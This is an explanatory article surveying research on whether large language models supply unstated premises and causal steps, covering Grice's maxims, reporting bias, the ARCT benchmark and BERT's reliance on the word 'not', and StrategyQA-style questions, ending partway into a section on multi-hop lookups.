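# How well large language models infer unstated reasoning and causal steps in text

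## What texts leave unsaid, and how to test whether a model supplies it

Writers leave out premises and causal steps that they expect readers to supply, and readers mostly do so without effort. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now read, check and grade human writing, so it matters whether they supply the same premises and steps. Researchers in argumentation studies, computational linguistics and education have built tests of this, but they use different terms, and a good score on one test can mean something quite different from a good score on another.

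Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, give a small example: the weather report predicts rain, so you should take an umbrella. Listeners need no further explanation, but the conclusion *u* ("take an umbrella") does not follow logically from the premise *r* ("the weather report predicts rain") alone. It follows once the rule *r → u* ("if the weather report predicts rain, take an umbrella") is added. That rule depends on other unstated premises: forecasts are fairly reliable, you are going outside, umbrellas keep rain off, and you would rather be dry. The number of missing premises therefore depends on how finely the reasoning is divided into steps.

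Causal claims have gaps of the same kind. "Additional CO2 in the air has promoted growth in global plant biomass" names a cause and an effect and nothing in between. Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, print three routes from one to the other, all generated by language models:

- excess CO2 → increased atmospheric humidity → enhanced photosynthesis → increased plant growth → more plant biomass
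- excess CO2 → global warming → melting permafrost → increased nutrient availability → increased plant growth → more plant biomass
- excess CO2 → global warming → increased precipitation → improved water availability → increased plant growth → more plant biomass

A reader who remembers school biology will probably think of a shorter route. Plants take in CO2 for photosynthesis, so more CO2 can speed it up directly. The list omits this route and includes photosynthesis only by way of humidity. Any of the four routes would make sense of the sentence, and a reader can't tell from the sentence which one its writer had in mind.

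The umbrella argument is an enthymeme, an argument that leaves its conclusion or at least one premise unstated. Most real arguments are enthymemes, according to *A Logic-based Framework for Decoding Enthymemes in Argument Maps* (2025). The rule *r → u* is the argument's warrant, the premise that licenses the move from a reason to a claim. Each route from CO2 to biomass is a causal chain, a sequence of at least three events, each causing the next. An "implicit step" is any premise or event that a text relies on but does not state.

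### Why speakers leave steps out

The standard account comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, started from the idea that talk is normally a cooperative activity, in which each person tries to say what the purpose of the exchange calls for at that point. Under this cooperative principle Grice placed four categories of maxims:

- Quantity: say as much as the exchange requires, and no more.
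- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Grice's maxim of Quantity asks speakers to give as much information as is needed and no more. He compared it to helping someone mend a car. A mechanic who needs four screws expects to be handed four, not two or six. Stating that umbrellas keep rain off is like handing over six, because it gives hearers more than they need. Grice had doubts about the "no more" half of the maxim, since saying too much might merely waste time, and the demand for relevance might already rule it out. But he also saw that excess can mislead, because hearers may look for some special point in the extra information. A friend who is told that umbrellas keep rain off may wonder why the speaker mentioned it.

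The maxims can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes a speaker who must either say less than the listener wants or say something without enough evidence. This matters when interpreting what a text omits. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) considers a photograph of a boy throwing a ball. People who caption it are unlikely to add that the ball will then fall. They may find this too obvious to say (Quantity) or lack the evidence to say it (Quality), and the caption doesn't show which.

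A missing step might be one the writer took for granted, one the writer didn't know, or one that doesn't exist. Allein and Moens (2026), in *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery*, observe that people skip intermediate events when they assume shared background knowledge or find the connection obvious, but that the stated connection may itself be wrong, a mere correlation, or a deliberate attempt to mislead. A reader who fills every gap charitably will therefore supply steps that make bad arguments seem sound.

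School answers are an awkward case for Grice's account. The teacher already knows the physics, so by the ordinary rules of conversation the student has little reason to spell it out. But the student is writing to show knowledge, and can lose marks for leaving out what the teacher already knows.

### Four tasks that look alike

At least four different abilities go by names like "handling implicit premises". The umbrella argument can serve as test material for all of them.

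| Task | What the model receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The argument, with no hint that anything is missing | Detect that the conclusion needs a further premise |
| Choosing | The argument and some candidate premises | Pick the one that makes the argument work |
| Generating | The argument and a request for the missing premise | Write the premise |
| Judging what the writer meant | The argument and a particular premise | Decide whether this writer relied on it |

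Researchers have long worked separately on identifying arguments with unstated premises, choosing the missing premise from a set of candidates, and generating it. *Implicit Premise Generation with Discourse-aware Commonsense Knowledge Models* (2021) contrasts its own task, generation, with Boltužić and Šnajder's work on identifying enthymemes in online discussions and with a test by Habernal and colleagues in which a system chooses between two candidate warrants.

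Tests that have a model choose between options are the easiest to score, because they have an answer key. They are also the easiest to pass without making the inference being tested. Guessing between two options is right half the time, and the wording of the options may contain a shortcut, a surface cue that predicts the right answer.

A model asked to write the missing step has no answer options to choose from, but the request still reveals that there is a gap and usually where it is. Feng and Hunter, for example, give DeepSeek v3.2 a premise and a claim and ask for one, two or three short statements leading from the premise to the claim. A model can do this well and still pass over the same gap when asked only to summarise the argument.

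Even a premise that fits the argument may not be the one the writer had in mind. In another of Feng and Hunter's examples, a writer argues that comment sections have not failed, because they add a lot to the piece and the writer looks forward to reading them. The suggested bridging premise is that comment sections are a welcome distraction from the writer's work. That would support the claim, but the writer never mentions work. Allein and Moens acknowledge this limit in their own task. Their causal graphs represent explanations people might give, which may be incomplete, contested or false. That is acceptable for studying a debate, but someone marking a student's work has to decide what that particular student understood.

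### How a model works, and a second meaning of "implicit reasoning"

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text by having it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the model, to improve the predictions. Further training on example answers and on ratings of its output teaches it to follow instructions. In ordinary use the parameters stay fixed, and the user steers the model with a prompt, which is text that sets out the task. A prompt can include worked examples (few-shot) or none (zero-shot). Allein and colleagues used zero-shot prompts because examples might have biased the models toward a particular number of chains or level of detail. Without a search tool or other outside source, a model can fill a gap in the prompt only with what it retained from training.

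A model can also write out intermediate steps before it answers, in what is called a chain of thought. Each step becomes part of the input for what comes next. If the model writes "the speaker assumes you want to stay dry", the final answer can draw on that previously implicit step. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem this way at length. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 as typical examples, though both are now old by the standards of the field. The extra text helps with a missing premise only if some of it addresses that premise.

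The phrase "implicit reasoning" in that survey's title can cause confusion because researchers use it in two senses. Li and colleagues use it for something that happens inside a model. In their definition, a model takes an input *x*, goes through intermediate steps *z₁, …, z_M*, and produces an answer *a* that depends on both. The reasoning is explicit if the model writes out the steps as text, and implicit if the steps stay in its internal states and it outputs only *a*. Other researchers use the phrase for what an author leaves out of a text. Singh and colleagues called their 2022 collection a corpus of "Implicit Reasoning in Arguments", and *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026) cites it.

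The internal kind is better called latent reasoning, which means reaching an answer that needs several steps without writing the steps down. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) uses the term for multi-step inference in a model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes while processing text. Part of the appeal is that a hidden state can carry more information than a written token. The survey estimates that a token carries about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each carries 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as much.

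Implicit steps and latent reasoning can each occur without the other. "Ann is taller than Bob, and Bob is taller than Cy; who is shortest?" leaves nothing important unsaid, but a model that replies "Cy" straight away has combined two facts without writing out the connection. With the umbrella argument, a model can state the missing premise in a chain of thought, which supplies an implicit step with little or no latent reasoning. Experiments on latent reasoning are therefore only indirect evidence of how well a model supplies implicit steps, since they test how well it connects facts when it doesn't write the connection out.

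### Reporting bias as a possible cause of failure

One possible reason a model might fail to supply an obvious step follows almost directly from Grice. If people seldom write down the obvious, it will seldom appear in the text a model learns from. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme gave the name "reporting bias" to the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. For people, "was late" appeared about 369,000 times and "was on time" about 24,000 times.

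Texts underreport consequences as well as events. Gordon and Van Durme point out that nobody writes "I paid for the book and then I owned it", because the second half is certain given the first. Their list of things that texts hardly ever state also includes the principle that if A causes B and B causes C, it is usually fair to say that A causes C. Implicit steps consist of such unstated consequences and principles. Allein and colleagues apply this point to causal chains, where writers often omit the mechanism between a cause and its effect, so training text covers mechanisms poorly.

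Texts do imply obvious facts that they don't state, however. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" makes sense only if dropped glasses tend to break. A system that generalises across many such sentences could learn these facts even though none of the sentences states them.

Early models did this rather badly. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, compared how often people do various things with the scores that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave to the matching verbs. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, where zero is a perfect match, the distance from the real frequencies was 2.94 for raw web counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for BERT and GPT-2. The models had learned some trivial facts that nobody states, but they exaggerated rare events even more than their training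 text did. Asked for the result of a man turning on a faucet, the largest GPT-2 produced one continuation in which the man's blood was sprayed everywhere.

Larger models did better, at least on simple facts. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models including PaLM and GPT-3 for the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. Events seemed harder for models. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) argued that models correctly give impossible events low scores because such events hardly ever appear in text, but that heavy coverage of unusual events makes it harder for models to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

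The best recent evidence that scale is not always enough comes from vision-language models, which process images together with text. Kamath and colleagues estimated that only 0.1% of captions in the huge LAION collection express a spatial relation. On tests of spatial relations, counting, negation and time, open-source models averaged 54 points below people. More data and bigger models did not close the gap, but captions from annotators told to include such details helped. Captions are short and have little context, so this result may not carry over to models that learn from whole articles and books.

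If reporting bias explains why a model misses an unstated step, the model should lack knowledge of that step, which can be tested by asking for it directly. If the model answers correctly but misses the same step when it reads a text that depends on it, it has the knowledge, and the failure must have another cause.

### Scoring the answers

Suppose experts agree that a text leaves out 10 steps. A model proposes 8, of which 6 are on the experts' list. Precision is the share of the model's proposals that are right, 6/8 or 0.75. Recall is the share of the experts' steps that the model found, 6/10 or 0.60. F1 combines the two:

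F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A model that proposed 40 steps and hit 9 of the 10 would have a recall of 0.90 but a precision of only 0.225, and its F1 would drop to 0.36. Calculating these scores requires a list of right answers. Such a list is hard to draw up for the CO2 claim, and a good chain can be counted as an error because nobody thought of it beforehand.

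Grading studies usually compare a model's scores with those of an expert who grades the same answers by the same rubric, the written criteria for awarding marks. For example, both might judge whether each of 100 student answers earns credit for a certain causal step.

| | Model gives credit | Model gives no credit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert gives credit | 40 | 20 |
| Expert gives no credit | 10 | 30 |

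They agree on 70 answers. But some of that would happen by luck. The expert gives credit 60% of the time and the model 50%, so two raters with those habits who never read the answers would still agree on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50% of them. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, which can still be a lot. For example, if two raters each give credit to 90 out of 100 answers and agree on 82, kappa is 0, because chance alone would produce 82% agreement. For marks on a scale, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises disagreements by the square of their size, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

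The model under-credits the 20 answers in the table's upper right corner, giving them a lower score than the expert does, and over-credits the 10 in the lower left, giving them a higher one. For example, a rubric might ask for the role of photosynthesis, and a student might write "there is more CO2, so plants grow more". If the expert thinks the student plainly had photosynthesis in mind and the model withholds the mark because the word is absent, the model under-credits. If the expert sees no sign that the student knew the mechanism, and the model fills it in and awards the mark, it over-credits. A model that is good at generating missing steps could be especially prone to over-crediting. Kappa would still be 0.40 if the 20 and the 10 were swapped, although the model would then be too generous with students instead of too strict.

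## Choosing the missing premise of an argument

One way to avoid listing every acceptable premise is to supply two candidates and ask which one fits. The best-known test of this kind is the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT). Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, built it from readers' comments on the *New York Times* website. Each item gives a reason, a claim and two opposed warrants. One warrant makes the reason support the claim, and the other makes the same reason support the opposite claim. This is one of the test items:

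- **Reason:** People can choose not to use Google.
- **Claim:** Google is not a harmful monopoly.
- **Warrant 1:** Other search engines do not redirect to Google.
- **Warrant 2:** All other search engines redirect to Google.

Warrant 1 is correct because separate search engines give people who avoid Google an alternative. If the other search engines all redirected to Google, people would have no real choice, and the reason would look more like evidence of a monopoly. The model's input also includes the debate's title and a short description.

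The correct warrant doesn't have to be true, because the task is to find the premise the argument relies on. In another item, a commenter argues that marijuana is not a gateway drug, because milk isn't one either and most people drink it as children. This argument relies on the premise that milk is similar to marijuana. Habernal and colleagues call this a false analogy, but the premise is still the correct warrant.

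### Where the two warrants came from

The commenters had left their warrants unstated, so crowdworkers wrote them by working backwards. For example, one commenter had argued that it should be illegal to declaw your cat, because cats need their claws for defence and instinct. The workers first reversed the claim to "it should be legal" and wrote a premise that would make the same reason support it, "most house cats don't face enemies". They then changed that premise as little as possible so that it supported the original claim, which gave "most house cats face enemies".

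This doesn't work for every argument, since some reasons can't plausibly support the opposite claim. Workers also threw out warrants that had little to do with the reason, and pairs in which both warrants made sense. Habernal and colleagues began with 5,000 comments and ended with 1,970 items, which they split into 1,210 for training, 316 for development and 444 for testing.

Habernal and colleagues gave 173 people ten questions each from the test, and the average score was 79.8%. Those with extensive training in reasoning, logic or argumentation averaged 90.9%. Knowing the topic made no significant difference. The best neural network the researchers tried scored 56.0%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

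One of their simpler baselines used a language model to estimate how probable the wording of each warrant was, then picked the less probable one, because the right warrant was an edited version of the wrong one and might read slightly worse. This rule, which ignores the argument, scored 61.7% on the development items but only 50.0% on the test items. The way the workers wrote the warrants had apparently left traces in the wording.

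### BERT and the word "not"

ARCT became a public contest in 2018, and only one of the systems entered scored above 60%. Google released the language model BERT later that year. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained BERT on the ARCT training items 20 times with different random starting points. Its best run scored 77% on the test items, three points below the average for untrained people. The median was 71.2%, and BERT learned little in five of the 20 runs.

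Niven and Kao didn't believe it. To solve the Google item, a system has to know that Google is a search engine and how redirects bear on whether consumers have a choice. Nothing in 1,210 training items teaches that. So they looked for shortcuts, starting with single words and pairs of words in the warrants. For any such cue they calculated two numbers:

- **coverage**, the share of all items in which the cue appears in one warrant but not the other
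- **productivity**, the share of those items in which the warrant with the cue is the right one

In the training items, exactly one of the two warrants contained "not" 66% of the time (a coverage of 0.66), and that warrant was the correct one in 65% of those cases (a productivity of 0.65). A system that picks the warrant with "not" whenever only one has it, and guesses otherwise, will therefore be right on about 60% of the training items (0.66 × 0.65 + 0.34 × 0.5) without reading the arguments. Often only one warrant in a pair has "not" because the quickest way to reverse a sentence is to add or delete that word.

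But "not" can't fully explain BERT's performance. In the test items its productivity was only 0.52, and the same rule would score about 51.5%. Niven and Kao also found many weaker cues, including "is", "do", "are" and pairs such as "will not", and they suspected that BERT combined cues in subtler ways than their word counts could show.

To test this, they trained and tested BERT on the warrants alone, without the reason or the claim. With no argument for a warrant to fit, BERT should have scored 50%, the same as guessing, but its best run scored 71%.

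That left six points to explain. Adding the reason back raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two, so Niven and Kao concluded that cues accounted for all of BERT's performance. This sum is rough because it compares the best runs of a model whose results varied a lot from run to run. The median score fell to 57.4% with the reason added and to 50.3% with the claim added. Their next experiment is much better evidence for their conclusion.

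### Why mirrored items remove the cue

Every ARCT item contains the material for a second one. The wrong warrant makes the reason support the opposite claim, so if you negate the claim, the wrong warrant becomes the right one. Niven and Kao made such a copy of every item and added the copies to the originals. In the mirrored Google item the reason and the two warrants stay as they were, and only the claim and the right answer change:

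| | Original item | Mirrored item |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
| Right warrant | Warrant 1, the one with "not" | Warrant 2, the one without |
| Result of picking the warrant with "not" | Right | Wrong |

A system that uses only the warrants must therefore make the same choice both times, so it will be right once and wrong once. This holds for any cue in the warrants, including cues that nobody has discovered. It also holds for a system that uses both the reason and the warrants, because the reason doesn't change either. Only a system that uses the claim can score above 50%.

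After training on the original items, BERT scored a median of 50% on the mirrored set, which is chance, and 53% in its best run. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That seems fair for these runs, since even a partial grasp of the arguments should have raised the score above chance. The result doesn't show that BERT was incapable of learning the task, because the available cues worked most of the time and training therefore put little pressure on it to learn anything else.

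Mirroring does not remove every shortcut. The rule "if the claim contains 'not', pick the warrant with 'not'; otherwise pick the one without" gets the Google item right in both versions without any knowledge of monopolies. When Niven and Kao trained on negated items too, scores rose above chance. They attributed this to patterns linking the wording of claims to the wording of warrants, and avoided the problem in their main experiment by training on data in which those patterns were different.

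### Larger models and five options

By 2025 the models were far larger, and researchers could test them with a prompt alone, without training them on a benchmark's items. This gave the models less chance to learn the items' peculiarities. In *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues (2025) prompted models this way on a much bigger test, the Argument Reasoning Tasks (ART) dataset, which has 112,212 multiple-choice questions.

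The study used seven collections of arguments in which earlier researchers had marked the premises, conclusions and links between them. The material included student essays, medical abstracts and US election debates. For each question, the researchers removed one or two components from an argument and offered five options, with the wrong ones drawn at random from elsewhere in the same text. When one component is missing, random guessing gives an accuracy of about 20%.

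Sixteen tasks cover different argument structures. In the task closest to ARCT, the missing premise is *linked*, meaning that it supports the conclusion only in combination with another premise. For example, "it is raining" and "it is bad to get wet" are linked because neither gives you much reason to take an umbrella without the other. The table shows F1 scores on the election debates, in percent, for four of the seven models in the main experiment.

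| What is missing | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One premise | 68 | 73 | 68 | 10 |
| One linked premise | 74 | 73 | 59 | 17 |
| Both linked premises | 58 | 58 | 21 | 2 |
| A second two-step route to the same conclusion | 31 | 29 | 0 | 0 |

The stronger models were good, though far from perfect, at finding a single missing premise. All scores were lower when two pieces were missing. Gemechu and colleagues also tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on finding two premises that each support a conclusion independently. It scored 42%, compared with 32% for GPT-4o.

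The researchers' conclusion that language models "are not capable of understanding argumentative reasoning structures" is stronger than their results justify. Some of the lowest scores are too low to be failures of reasoning. On a set of short texts, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.4% at finding one missing premise, although it scored 42% on student essays and blind guessing would have given it about 20%. Perhaps it answered in a format that the scoring program didn't recognise. The researchers also have no human score on the same questions. They offer the agreement between the annotators, a kappa of 0.6, as a ceiling, but the annotators were doing a different and harder job.

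The scores also depend heavily on the wrong options. GPT-4o averaged 90% on chains of reasoning in scientific papers and 54% on chains from a British political talk show. Gemechu and colleagues concluded that the papers were easier because their wrong options, which were drawn at random, were more likely to be about a different topic. A paper had 324 argument components on average, compared with 15 in an excerpt from the talk show.

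A more basic difference from ARCT is that the writers stated the missing premises in ART, and the researchers then removed them. This has the advantage of giving the test an undisputed answer key, but a premise that someone wrote down is probably not the kind that people leave out because it is obvious. The model may even have been given the answer. Gemechu and colleagues describe the context as the sentences around the missing component, yet the caption to their diagram lists the right answer as part of the context. If the context did include the answer, the model only had to recognise which stated sentence plays a given role, without inferring an implicit step.

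### Letting two models argue

Ku, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLM Debate Unveils the Premise Left Unsaid*, had two language models debate which of two premises an argument relied on. Over several rounds, the models criticised the competing premises and converged on one. On a benchmark of these two-option questions, the pair chose more accurately than a single language model or earlier neural systems.

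Ku and colleagues found that using two models improved accuracy because the models revised their choices in response to opposing views, not because two models made more attempts than one. When the researchers assigned each model a position to defend, accuracy dropped because the models stuck to bad arguments.

This kind of debate requires candidate premises in advance. It can help a model determine why one premise fits better than another, but no debater can defend the right premise if it isn't among the candidates.

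### Checking the premise with a logic solver

A different approach is to have a language model write the premise and then check, by formal logic, whether the claim follows. Feng and Hunter built a pipeline for this in 2026 and tried it on ARCT. It works in four steps:

1. DeepSeek v3.2 writes one to three statements linking the reason to the claim.
2. A parser turns each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, and a translator turns the graph into a logical formula.
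3. A matching step decides which parts of the formulas mean the same thing and which conflict.
4. A solver checks whether the premises could all be true and the claim false. If not, the claim follows.

Step 3 is needed because a solver has no information about what words mean. It treats "walk" and "move" as unrelated symbols, so it can't derive that a tiger is moving from "a tiger is walking in the cage". The pipeline therefore compares the phrases by numerical similarity. "Tiger walks" and "tiger moves" score 0.85, above the threshold of 0.6 that Feng and Hunter use in this example, so the pipeline treats them as one symbol and the solver can make the inference.

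They then measured how often the solver agreed that the claim followed, over 250 ARCT items:

| Premise added to the reason | Share of items in which the claim followed |
|---|---|
| None | 27.6% |
| ARCT's own right warrant | 29.2% |
| One generated statement | 48.0% |
| Two generated statements | 49.6% |
| Three generated statements | 56.0% |

Surprisingly, the official right answer (second row) hardly helped. This must be partly because ARCT's warrants don't logically complete the argument. "Other search engines do not redirect to Google" implies "Google is not a harmful monopoly" only if you add that a company people can easily avoid isn't a harmful monopoly. DeepSeek's statements can fill in more of these missing steps. They may also have an unfair advantage, because DeepSeek was given the claim and instructed to finish at it. Statements that use the claim's words will pass the matching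 step more easily, whether or not they are good premises.

The first row suggests that the matching is too loose. The solver found that the claim followed from the reason alone in more than a quarter of the items. This is very unlikely to be right, because researchers picked these arguments for having a gap.

Feng and Hunter also had DeepSeek write *unhelpful* chains, which led away from the claim, and tested whether the pipeline could distinguish them from the helpful ones. With three statements, its best F1 for recognising the helpful chains was 0.58. The test had equal numbers of each kind, so labelling every chain helpful would have scored 0.67.

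The pipeline also could not do ARCT in its original form. Feng and Bikakis (2026), in *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty*, ran it on all 444 test items with the original pairs of warrants. It picked the right warrant in 33 items, failed in 26, and returned a tie in the other 385. The ties arose because it gave each warrant only a yes or no, and usually gave both the same answer.

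Their remedy was to give each warrant a graded score, which they call logical resistance:

resistance = (extra conflict caused by forcing the claim to be true / maximum possible conflict) − share of the claim already supported

If the premises imply the claim, forcing the claim to be true causes no conflict and the premises already support all of it, so the resistance is 0 − 1 = −1. If the premises contradict the claim, the resistance is 1 − 0 = 1. The program chooses the warrant with the lower score. It is often unclear which phrases in the premises bear on which phrases in the claim, so the program averages the score over many possible ways of linking them.

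This cut the ties to 7% and raised accuracy to 50.9%. With ties broken at random, the new method would average 54.3% and the old one 50.8%, both close to guessing. Feng and Bikakis also tried a much simpler method. They gave an off-the-shelf classifier the reason with each warrant in turn, and it rated how strongly the text implied the claim. This method scored 70.05%. The classifier had not been trained on ARCT, so it can't have picked up the cues that BERT learned from the training items, but they did not test it on mirrored items.

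Using logic lowers accuracy, at least for now, but it produces a record of the formulas and links behind each decision, which a person can inspect.

*Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* reports better results for a similar pipeline on short argumentative texts. The task was to decide whether a claim followed from a premise, contradicted it or was unrelated to it. Accuracy rose from 42.6% without added premises to 55.5% with four generated ones, compared with 33% for guessing. But the researchers told DeepSeek the correct relation before it wrote the premises, and they had it write none for the unrelated pairs. A model told that a claim follows will write premises that make it follow, so the solver partly recovers an answer the researchers supplied. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about whether the model could work out the relation by itself.

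### What a right choice shows

Choosing between the two options for the Google argument is much easier than finding the missing premise without them. Without the options, most people would probably suggest something like "a company isn't a harmful monopoly if its customers can leave", and hardly anyone would mention redirects. The options introduce redirects and show that the answer depends on them, so the model only has to work out which of two nearly identical sentences supports the conclusion. That still requires inference, and a model that does it reliably has some grasp of how reasons support claims.

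Gemechu and colleagues had GPT-4o write the missing components for 95 of their examples. Two experts judged the results, accepting answers that suited the argument even if they didn't match the original. GPT-4o's F1 was 25.8%, well below its usual scores when choosing from five options. It mostly copied or joined sentences already in the text. The sample was small and the experts agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44), so the exact figure is unreliable, but the drop is large.

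An answer key also doesn't show that one argument can have several good completions. *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* gives the example of a writer who says that landfills produce a lot of odour and are therefore a bad way to handle our trash. When asked for one missing premise, DeepSeek wrote that odour is a negative environmental impact. When asked for six, it wrote that odour indicates poor decomposition, that decomposition releases harmful gases, that these pollute the air, that polluted air harms health, and so on. Both versions support the claim, but the writer may have meant only that bad smells are unpleasant.

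Habernal and colleagues knew about this problem. They cite an earlier study by Boltužić and Šnajder in which annotators wrote out missing premises freely and their answers varied widely in depth and content. Habernal and colleagues got around this by offering two opposed warrants. That works for scoring, but the "right" warrant is one that a crowdworker invented and that the commenter may never have thought of. In one ARCT item, for example, the correct answer is the premise that comment sections are a welcome distraction from work, which the writer of the argument never hinted at.

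Both options in a two-choice item can be reasonable. Feng and Bikakis checked 50 items from another missing-premise test, which they had assembled from existing data, and found nine in which both candidates plausibly supported the claim. A model marked wrong on such an item hasn't made a mistake. ARCT should have fewer of these items, because its workers checked that only one warrant made sense.

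These studies offer almost no direct evidence about the models of late 2026. GPT-4o and o1-preview date from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. Feng and Bikakis used GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, for a first check of their test items, which one of them then reviewed, but they didn't test the model itself. The scores above therefore don't show the limits of what models can do today.

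A new model's score on the old ARCT items would be hard to interpret, because the items and their answers have been on the public web for years. Gemechu and colleagues think that the training data of recent models very likely includes the popular reasoning benchmarks. The mirrored copies offer some protection, since a model that had only memorised the original answers would fail them. But Niven and Kao put their materials online too, in 2019, so a model could have memorised both versions of each argument. Testing a current model properly would require new, unpublished arguments in mirrored pairs.

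## Answering questions whose steps are not stated

In ARCT the missing premise is on the page, and the model only has to recognise it. Ordinary questions can also depend on unstated steps, which the model has to come up with itself. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, a benchmark of such questions. Every answer is yes or no, so scoring is easy.

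To answer "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", you need to know when Aristotle lived, when laptops first appeared, and which came first. Aristotle died in 322 BC and laptops date from around 1980, so the answer is no. The question doesn't mention dates, so the reader has to think of comparing them. "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" requires the same steps, but its wording makes them clear.

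Geva and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb for telling explicit questions from implicit ones. A question is explicit if you can write out its steps using only the question's own words, plus grammatical words like "when" and "the", and implicit if you need new words.

Some questions require a longer series of unstated steps. To answer "Can a microwave melt a Toyota Prius battery?", you need to know what kind of battery a Prius has, what it is made of, that material's melting point, and whether a microwave gets that hot. Each step depends on the answer to the one before, whereas to answer whether Aristotle used a laptop, you can look up when he lived and when laptops were invented in either order. Dependent steps are much harder for language models when they can't write anything down.

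Crowdworkers wrote the questions. Each worker was given a term from Wikipedia, such as "silk", and the answer the question should have. Geva and colleagues then tried every question on eight small models. Five models stayed the same throughout, and a question failed if at least four of them got it right. The researchers kept retraining the other three on the growing collection, so that they would pick up any habits of the workers that gave answers away, as the word "not" did in ARCT. A question also failed if all three of these models got it right. More than half of the questions failed. The final set has 2,780 questions, which average under ten words and about three steps.

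Other workers wrote out the steps. Two of them did this separately for the same 50 questions and followed the same reasoning steps in 44. People agree much less when they fill in the missing premises of arguments, but these workers had some help from seeing the facts that the question's author had noted down.

The researchers answered 100 of the questions themselves, with Wikipedia open, and got 87% right. Most of their errors came from failing to find the evidence. Their best baseline system scored about 66%, and always answering "no" would have scored 54%. They also tried giving a model (a version of RoBERTa) part of the work already done:

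| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 63.6% |
| The question and the right Wikipedia paragraphs | 70.7% |
| The right paragraphs and the written steps, with another model's answers to the earlier steps filled in | 72.0% |

The right evidence improved results by seven points, and adding the steps improved them by about one more point. This is surprising if finding the steps is what makes these questions hard.

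### Naming the steps and still getting the answer wrong

In *Inferring Implicit Relations in Complex Questions with Language Models*, Katz, Geva and Berant (2022) separated finding the steps from carrying them out. They took 615 questions from StrategyQA and two similar collections, CREAK and CSQA2, and had crowdworkers list what a person would need to look up to answer each one. One question asks whether a stool would help a Lusotitan, a very tall dinosaur, reach the top of an almond tree. The answer key has two entries, (Lusotitan, height) and (almond tree, height), although the question never mentions height. Three to five workers annotated each question, producing 2,673 annotations for the benchmark, which is called ImplicitRelations.

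Katz and colleagues gave a GPT-3 model, text-davinci-002, 16 worked examples and then a new question. It named 53% of the required properties for StrategyQA, 54% for CREAK and 59% for CSQA2. When the researchers gave it only the things mentioned in the question ("Lusotitan; almond tree"), it named between 19% and 33%. So the model was using the question, not just guessing which properties people usually ask about.

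These scores may be a little low. The researchers' program matched phrases by numerical similarity, with a cut-off of 0.51. In a question about whether Campbell's Soup is good for high blood pressure, it scored the similarity between "ingredients" and "sodium content" at 0.38 and counted a miss, though either phrase would lead most people to consider the soup's salt.

Katz and colleagues then had the model answer the questions. Giving it the workers' list of what to look up did not improve its accuracy on any of the three collections. Nor was it more accurate on questions for which it had named the right properties itself (correlations between −0.02 and 0.06). Having the model write its own list first helped only on CSQA2, where accuracy rose by 4.5 points. This is odd, since the workers' list did not help on the same questions.

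GPT-3 could therefore often find the steps and still get the answer wrong. Katz and colleagues suggest that the model struggled to retrieve the relevant facts and reason over them, but their experiment can't show which of these went wrong. An entry like (Lusotitan, height) identifies the fact to look up but doesn't include the height, and the model had to reply "true" or "false" without writing the height down. It may not have known how tall a Lusotitan was, or it may have known both heights but been unable to compare them without writing them down.

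### Two lookups in a single pass

To tell these apart, researchers use questions that combine two facts the model can state separately. A typical prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer is Stevie Wonder, and his mother was called Lula. Researchers call each lookup a "hop". They call Stevie Wonder the "bridge entity", because he connects the two facts and the prompt doesn't name him. If the model has to reply with the mother's name immediately, it must identify Stevie Wonder by latent reasoning.

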